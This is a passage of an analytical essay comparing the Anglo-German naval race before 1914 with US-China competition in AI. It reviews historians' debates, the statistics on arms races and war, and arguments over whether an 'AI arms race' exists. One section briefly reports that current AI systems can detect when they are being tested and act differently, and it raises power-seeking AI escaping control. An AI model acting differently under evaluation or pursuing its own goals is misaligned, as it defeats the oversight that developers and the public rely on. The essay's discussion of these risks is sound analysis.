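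This sequence connects German shipbuilding to Grey's promise, but it has two weak points. France had its own reasons to concentrate in the Mediterranean, where Italy and Austria-Hungary were building dreadnoughts, so it might have moved its ships anyway. The promise also did not bring Britain into the war. On 3 August Germany offered to keep its fleet away from the French coast if Britain stayed neutral, which would have satisfied the promise without Britain having to fight. Britain declared war on 4 August, after German troops had entered Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in 1839.

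Other explanations of British entry give the German fleet a smaller role. Christopher Clark argues in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) that Britain had come to terms with France and Russia mainly to protect its empire from them. If so, Britain might have been on their side in 1914 even without a German fleet. Ferguson stresses party politics. Liberal ministers who disliked the war knew that if their government fell, the Conservatives would take office and intervene anyway, so most of them stayed in office.

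Even so, years of naval rivalry had made it easier for ministers and voters to believe that a Germany in control of Belgium and France would be a danger to Britain. Stevenson, despite his emphasis on armies, calls the naval race a major reason why the British government and public accepted war. Bönker thinks it influenced the British decision. Britain might have fought even without the naval race, since it had opposed earlier bids to dominate the continent, including Napoleon's. But the cabinet was close to splitting, and distrust of Germany could have been enough to decide the question.

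### A larger war

Without Britain, the war would still have involved at least five countries: Germany, Austria-Hungary, Serbia, Russia and France. British entry brought in India, Canada, Australia and the rest of the empire, and Japan joined later in August as Britain's ally. Britain could also lend money to its allies and blockade Germany, which made a quick German victory less likely. Germany responded to the blockade with submarine attacks on merchant ships, which helped bring in the United States in 1917. If the naval race helped bring Britain into the war, it contributed to all these effects.

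The German fleet may also have lengthened the war by taking money from the German army. In the decade before 1911 the navy had priority in German budgets, yet during the war its commanders were largely unwilling to risk the battleships. Spending the money on more army divisions might have let Germany defeat France in 1914. This is speculative, because money was not the only limit on the army. The Prussian War Ministry had opposed expansion because it feared that a larger army would be lower in quality and less reliable for putting down unrest at home.

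### Was Britain building against Germany?

Some historians, of whom Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert are the best known, doubt that Germany drove British naval policy. They argue that the Admiralty saw France and Russia as equal or greater threats for longer than historians traditionally thought. Those two countries had invested in armoured cruisers, which could attack British merchant ships on the oceans, while Germany's battle fleet could be confined to the North Sea. In their account, Admiral Fisher wanted to defend Britain with torpedo craft and the sea routes with battlecruisers, and the alarm about Germany was mainly useful for getting money from the Treasury.

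Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, rejects this. He doubts that France and Russia posed a threat after Japan destroyed the Russian fleet. British naval intelligence had been assessing the danger from Germany since the start of the century. Britain's fortified harbours faced France, while much of its east coast had little protection and lay closer to German naval ports than to British ones. Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships by August 1914, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to give up such ships.

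Kate Epstein, a historian at Rutgers University, sides with Sumida and Lambert and complains that analysts of US–China relations rely on outdated history. They typically cite Kennedy, who in turn cites Arthur Marder, an American historian whose books of 1940 and 1961 put the dreadnought race at the centre of British policy. Marder gathered his evidence on this period during four weeks in the Admiralty's records in 1938, where his access was restricted and he had to cite documents vaguely. Sumida and Lambert used far more archives and paid more attention to public finance and the world economy. Epstein wants analysts to think less about American decline and more about how the United States could use the strengths it still has, as Britain planned to use its hold on world trade.

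Her criticism shows that Marder's evidence was thin, but he could still have been right. Seligmann has also worked extensively in the Admiralty's records, and he agrees with Marder that Germany was the main threat. The dispute is sharpest over the years before 1908. Bönker finds that Germany had become a primary factor in British decisions by then. The answer therefore matters much more for explaining why Britain built HMS Dreadnought than for explaining the outbreak of war in August 1914.

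Seligmann's research also weakens the idea that Britain went to war because it feared German battleships. Most British admirals expected to win a battle easily and worried that the Germans would refuse to fight one. In 1909 Edmond Slade, a former director of naval intelligence, saw no danger of serious harm in home waters. He was more afraid that Germany would arm merchant ships to attack British trade. If the admirals felt this safe, the race probably influenced Britain's decision to go to war in 1914 more through politics and public opinion than through military need.

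### Counting disputes and wars

Political scientists have studied the question across many cases instead of one. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined which of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 became wars. He estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing before each dispute, multiplied the two rates, and counted a high product as an arms race.

| | War | No war | Share ending in war |
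|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race before the dispute | 23 | 5 | 82% |
| No arms race | 3 | 68 | 4% |

Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war and might help to cause it. In his data, a dispute was nearly twenty times as likely to end in war if an arms race preceded it.

Critics objected to how Wallace counted the world wars. His cases were pairs of countries, so one large war could supply many of them. In August 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary fought Britain, France and Russia, which makes six pairs but not six separate tests of whether arms races lead to war. Britain and Austria-Hungary, for example, had little quarrel of their own and went to war on 12 August because their allies were already fighting. Wallace even included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over.

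If, as an extreme case, all 23 wars in the top row came from the two world wars, counting each world war once would leave two wars in seven disputes, or 29%, compared with 4% without an arms race. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Splitting up the world wars therefore makes the danger look greater and the evidence look much stronger than they are.

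Multiplying the growth rates caused another problem. The product is 64 if two countries each raise spending by 8% a year, but it is also 64 if one raises it by 32% and the other by 2%, even though only one of them is then arming quickly.

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Diehl, 1983) repeated the test with a different measure and disputes from 1816 to 1970, and most of the effect disappeared. Three of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (23%), compared with nine of the other 73 (12%). A gap of that size would occur by chance about three times in ten.

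Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in 1997 by combining the rival measures of arms races with the rival lists of disputes. In one of her tests, war followed 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race (26%) and 17 of 204 without one (8%). She found a significant link whichever measure or list she used, and the link remained when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. Her result is the best of the three because it does not depend on one scholar's choices. It suggests that an arms race is a warning sign. However, in that test, about three-quarters of the disputes with an arms race ended without war, and more than half of the wars occurred without one.

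### Why a correlation cannot settle it

Arms races can be linked to war without causing it. Two countries that claim the same province are likely to arm against each other and also likely to fight. A government that already plans to attack will arm first. In both cases the arming predicts war, but stopping the arming might not prevent the war.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, calling for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. In the British and German case, a direct link would mean that one government went to war because of the balance of ships. An indirect link would run through something else, such as Britain's closer ties to France. A spurious link would mean that a deeper rivalry produced both the fleets and the war. The historical evidence gives little support to a direct link and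 some to an indirect one. The long antagonism that Kennedy describes is also consistent with a spurious link.

Crescenzi and Diehl also wanted more studies that follow countries over time. Wallace's method starts with disputes, so it leaves out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding them. It would also leave out the harm done by an arms race that caused more disputes without making each one more likely to end in war. Total military spending is a poor measure for Britain and Germany in particular, because much of Germany's late increase went to an army it needed against France and Russia. An index of total spending would count that increase as part of a race with Britain.

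### When arming makes sense

Samuel Huntington asked when arms races lead to war and when they substitute for it (Huntington 1987, a reprint of a 1958 essay). He thought races in numbers were more dangerous than races in quality. The years before 1914 fit this view fairly well. The land race was mostly about numbers of trained men, whereas Britain kept shifting the naval race toward quality by building larger ships with heavier guns. The Franco-Prussian case fits less well, because the two countries were competing in both numbers and new weapons before they went to war in 1870.

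In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2004) asks whether building up arms is the best way for a state to protect its security and other vital interests. If it is, the state should arm, even if doing so might provoke a war, because its alternatives are worse. If it is not, the resulting race makes the state less safe and war unnecessarily likely. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* adds a point from Glaser's work that the usual account of the security dilemma leaves out. Making a rival less secure can be worthwhile, since it may deter the rival from attacking. It becomes a problem when the rival's response leaves the first state no better off, or worse off.

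By Glaser's test, Britain had good reasons to build more ships. It depended on imported food, it could afford the ships, and no treaty on offer would have protected its sea routes as well. The outbreak of war in 1914 does not show that building them was a mistake. A weaker British fleet would not have removed the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and it would have left Britain in more danger once the fighting began.

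Germany's programme was much harder to justify. Between 1905 and 1914 its naval budget roughly doubled, from 233 million marks to 479 million, although the greatest threats to Germany were on land. The fleet gave Britain a reason to move closer to France, and it was never strong enough to make Britain stay neutral. Slade's worries suggest that Germany could have threatened British trade with armed merchant ships for much less money. Seligmann calls the competition "unnecessary and unwinnable".

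The Navy Laws of 1908 and 1912 are harder to defend, however, than the first one. Tirpitz's risk theory had some basis when the first law passed in 1898, but much less by 1908, after Britain's agreements with France and Russia. By 1912 Britain had also shown that it would spend the money to keep its naval lead.

Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states, which want more than security, from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state, but an insecure one is harder to deal with because of the security dilemma. Germany before 1914 was some of both, since it wanted more influence overseas and feared a British attack on its fleet. Britain needed control of the sea in either case, so Germany's motives mattered less for how many ships Britain should build than for what it should offer Germany in negotiations.

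## The analogy in arguments about AI, and doubts that "arms race" fits

By Glaser's test, Britain was right to keep building warships, because it had no better way to protect itself. In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch reach much the same conclusion about the United States and AI. They were responding to a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Prasad and Welch accept that AI carries risks, but argue that falling behind China does too.

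### A race without a finish line

Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish line and a permanent result, and it hardly matters who led halfway. An indefinite race has no finish line, so a competitor's position matters the whole time, and one who falls behind can still recover. They call the naval race indefinite because neither country could gain an irreversible lead. They think the same is true of AI, and conclude that the United States must stay ahead continuously.

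Prasad and Welch get some of the naval history wrong. They write that by 1908 Germany had four dreadnoughts to Britain's two. Those numbers match the capital ships each country ordered in its 1908 budget, and also the battleships each launched that year, but not the sizes of the fleets. At the end of 1908 Britain had HMS Dreadnought and two battlecruisers in service, while Germany's first dreadnought did not enter service until October 1909. Britain also led by 12 to 9 in total orders. The mistake makes Germany seem to have overtaken Britain, which never happened. Prasad and Welch add that if Britain built one dreadnought, Germany could build two, but Britain ordered eight ships in its 1909 budget and Germany ordered four.

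The naval race had no fixed endpoint, but it nearly stopped in 1913, when Tirpitz accepted a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. A race of this kind can end when one side decides that it cannot afford to catch up.

Writers disagree about whether AI competition has a finish line. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, implies that it does. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* suggests that artificial general intelligence may arrive gradually, since nobody agrees on what would count as reaching it. If so, a short lag is less alarming because a country can recover from it. Prasad and Welch claim, for economic and military reasons, that even short gaps could have lasting consequences.

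The economic argument is that AI could raise growth so much that the gap between the two economies would widen exponentially. Its proponents cite the Second World War, in which the Allies' larger industrial base eventually overwhelmed enemies who had started with better equipment. But exponential growth does not by itself make a short delay disastrous. Suppose AI raised growth from 3% a year to 20%, and China got it six months after the United States. China's economy would end up about 8% smaller relative to America's than it would otherwise have been, and that ratio would stay constant while both grew at 20%. The gap would keep widening only if China remained without the technology or early AI sped up its own improvement. Lawfare also notes that AI products show few network effects (advantages that grow with the number of users), which would otherwise help the first company keep its market.

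The military reason concerns what the Cornell historian Nick Mulder calls "temporal claustrophobia", leaders' feeling that they must act now or never. Prasad and Welch fear that if China briefly matched the United States in AI, Xi Jinping might see a last chance to take Taiwan. They think a steady American lead would deter him. But one of Mulder's examples suggests a lead can be dangerous. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected their dependence on America to keep growing. German generals in 1914 were similarly worried about Russia, and Tirpitz became more belligerent once he was losing the naval race.

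A growing American lead could put China in that position. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present with 1945–49, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks China may be considering acting before its disadvantage becomes dangerous, most obviously to gain control of the Taiwan Strait and Taiwan's chip factories. So an American lead might prevent one kind of "now or never" decision but encourage another.

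### The Thucydides Trap

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, coined the term "Thucydides Trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The name comes from Thucydides, who wrote that Athens' rise and Sparta's fear of it made war between them inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 such rivalries over the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war.

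Britain and Germany are one of the 12 rivalries that ended in war in Graham Allison's study of the Thucydides Trap. Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8% in 1860 to 14.8% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9% to 13.6%. According to the case file, their rivalry, including the naval race, played a vital role in turning a Balkan conflict into the First World War. In *Beyond trade*, Allison calls the risks facing the United States and China "eerily similar" to those of Britain and Germany a century earlier. Xi has adopted the term too. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, he asked Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026 whether their countries could overcome the trap.

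Rendall and colleagues cite Allison's 2020 essay on the "AI superpowers" when they warn that superintelligence could emerge quickly and give one state a decisive advantage. A shift in power that took Germany half a century might then take a few years, leaving governments much less time to adjust.

However, 12 wars in 16 cases is weak evidence about the odds of war. Rivalries that faded away are easier to miss in history books than those that ended in war. If ten peaceful cases were missing from the list, adding them would lower the share ending in war from 75% to 46%. The cases also overlap. The Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Austria and Spain, appear in three of the first four, and Germany appears in both world wars. Neither of the two cases since 1945 led to war, and nuclear weapons are a likely reason.

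The entry on 1914 shows how flexible the categories are. Russia appears both as a supporter of Britain, the ruling power, and as a rising power that threatened Germany. The July crisis fits Germany's rivalry with Russia better than its rivalry with Britain. Against Russia, Germany was the established land power and feared its neighbour's rise. Applied to the present, this would be a warning about American fears of China at least as much as about Chinese ambition.

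Britain also faced two rising powers in the same years and fought only one of them. The American economy had overtaken Britain's in the 1870s, and the tonnage of the US Navy nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910. Yet the Admiralty quietly left the United States out of the two-power standard. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, said in 1901 that he would never quarrel with the Americans if he could avoid it. A year later he was convinced that Germany was building its fleet for a war with Britain. The case file attributes the difference to more pressing threats nearer home. That explanation is convincing, but it means that a rising power's location and what it builds can matter more than its rise. Lowy Institute (2026) also objects that the idea suits military confrontation between territorial powers and does not neatly fit rivalry over chips and AI standards.

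### Two old dangers and a new one

Rendall and colleagues treat past arms races as a reason not to hurry. They describe three dangers of racing to superintelligence. The first is losing, since at most one country can win and it may not be the United States. Germany, for example, started the naval race and finished it further from its goals.

They also think a race could lead to war. Faster weapons would leave commanders less time to decide, so governments might hand more decisions to machines, perhaps including the launch of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for automating nuclear retaliation, is a precedent. Because AI is hard to count, each side might also believe it was stronger and would win.

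Unlike the naval race, an AI race could produce a system that pursues its own goals and that nobody controls. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but this does not show them why a system behaves as it does. Current systems can often detect when researchers are testing them, and some then act differently. A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them, by taking resources they need in pursuit of some other goal. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

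This danger changes the case for racing. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that AI is clearly an arms race, because going fast may be a bad choice even for a selfish country.

An example with invented numbers shows when she would be right. Suppose a country values winning at 100, a rival's victory at 20 and loss of control at 0. If there is no danger of losing control and both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 60 on average. If one holds back, its rival wins and it gets 20, so racing is clearly better.

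If there is also a 10% chance of losing control when only the rival races, and a higher chance when both do, holding back is worth 18. If the chance with both racing is 40%, racing is worth 36 and is still the better choice. The two choices are equal at 70%, and at 80% racing is worth 12, so holding back is better. A country that minded its rival's victory less, and valued it at 60, would hold back if the chance with both racing were above about a third. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how likely a hurried project is to lose control and how bad it would be if the other side won.

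### Is AI a weapon?

Heather Roff, then a researcher at Cambridge, objected to the term "arms race" in 2019. Her article appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and was introduced by Mecklin in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*. Roff argued that countries were competing in research and in the use of AI throughout their economies, and that this was "not really an arms race". She also warned that describing the competition in military terms could produce policies that made real conflict more likely. Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyberspace writing in the same issue, also rejected the term, but thought China's technological rise might threaten democracy and human rights.

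The term affects how politicians argue. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on "Winning the AI Race", contrasted innovation with "European-style regulations". This shows that the term is useful to opponents of regulation, though they might have opposed regulation anyway.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security agrees with Roff that AI is not a weapon. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* he calls it a general-purpose technology, used across the economy like electricity or the internal combustion engine. He then applies a test from Michael Wallace, whose 1979 study linked arms races to war. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by competition between them rather than by domestic forces. Normal growth was 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while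 growth in an arms race was above 10% and sometimes as high as 25%.

Scharre gives the Anglo-German race as a classic example of an arms race, but it only partly qualifies. Britain's naval estimates, the sums the Admiralty asked Parliament for each year, rose from £32.3 million in 1908 to £35.1 million in 1909, £40.6 million in 1910 and £44.4 million in 1911, and had reached £51.5 million by 1914. The table gives the average growth of these estimates, of the German naval budget, and of the total military spending of the six European great powers.

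| Spending | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| British navy | 1908–1911 | 11.2% |
| British navy | 1911–1914 | 5.1% |
| German navy | 1905–1914 | 8.3% |
| Six great powers, all forces | 1908–1913 | 8.4% |

Only Britain's response to the 1909 scare exceeds 10%. The naval figures are also not adjusted for rising prices, so real growth was somewhat lower. Since hardly anyone would deny that there was a naval race, 10% is better treated as a rough guide. A long race can average less because governments pay for it in bursts.

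Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. This figure is a share of spending, while Wallace's test concerns growth, and spending that starts small can double every year and still be small. But Scharre's conclusion holds if the test applies to total military spending, as Wallace intended. AI spending would have had to rise from $5 billion to about $75 billion to raise the whole budget by 10% in one year. The navy, by contrast, took more than half of Britain's defence spending in 1914.

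### Competing to use it

Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that military AI was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense, and named the battleship race as an example of a real one. He said AI made up about 1% of the US defence budget. Defence leaders' spending, he said, suggested that their top priority was the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft, even if they might say it was AI.

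He calls the contest an "adoption competition". American laboratories might be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but he thinks the US military is at least five years behind the laboratories, and perhaps ten. If both militaries can get roughly the same technology, the one that learns to use it first will have the advantage. This is a strong objection to treating each new model as a new dreadnought, because a finished battleship added to a navy's strength almost at once, whereas an AI model does little for an army that has not reorganised to use it. The argument would weaken if militaries adopted AI much faster, or if one country's laboratories moved years ahead.

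Scharre still sees a security dilemma. If one side automates its forces to react faster, the other may have to do the same, even if neither trusts the machines. He calls this an "arms race in speed", and it could develop without any unusual growth in spending. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, quotes his comparison with stock markets, where trading programs have reacted to one another and caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but nobody can halt a war in the same way.

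Scharre also worries that militaries will skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case shows that militaries cut corners under pressure but is weak evidence of how many more they would cut in a race. Scharre thinks the Chinese military may skip more tests because it feels behind.

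### Private money and narrower races

An AI race may not show up in military budgets. Ferguson considers a scenario in which four American companies invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. Even the lower figure averages $800 billion a year, more than Scharre's figure for the entire US defence budget in 2020. The armed forces get some of the results cheaply. In the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude, a commercial model, alongside Palantir's Maven targeting system. A count of military AI spending would leave out the cost of developing Claude, whereas the naval estimates included the cost of developing a battleship.

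Scharre anticipated part of this reply in 2021. He granted that private investment would make the total much larger, but said most of it was not for weapons, so counting it would weaken the case for calling the competition an *arms* race. Another problem is that Wallace's definition requires the spending to come from rivalry between countries. Ferguson himself describes two races, one between companies and one between superpowers. The companies would probably invest heavily to beat one another even if China had no AI industry. But domestic pressures also contributed to Germany's naval buildup, so if this condition were applied strictly, the naval race might not count as an arms race either.

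Some writers accept the term "arms race" for AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists work on both sides, including a 2020 article by Crispin Rovere whose title says the AI race "is an Arms Race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars agree more than the public argument suggests. They tend to reject the term for AI as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses, but accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI.

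An AI arms race could plausibly start with drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that armies in smaller wars develop AI weapons under pressure, that the weapons spread, and that the great powers then feel they must match them. The paper distinguishes two claims, that such wars speed up military AI and that this makes war between great powers more likely, and warns that they are not equally well supported. Such a race might not show up in spending totals for years, because a drone costs very little compared with a warship. Better evidence would be a government changing what it buys, or how much it lets machines decide, in response to something its rival had just deployed.
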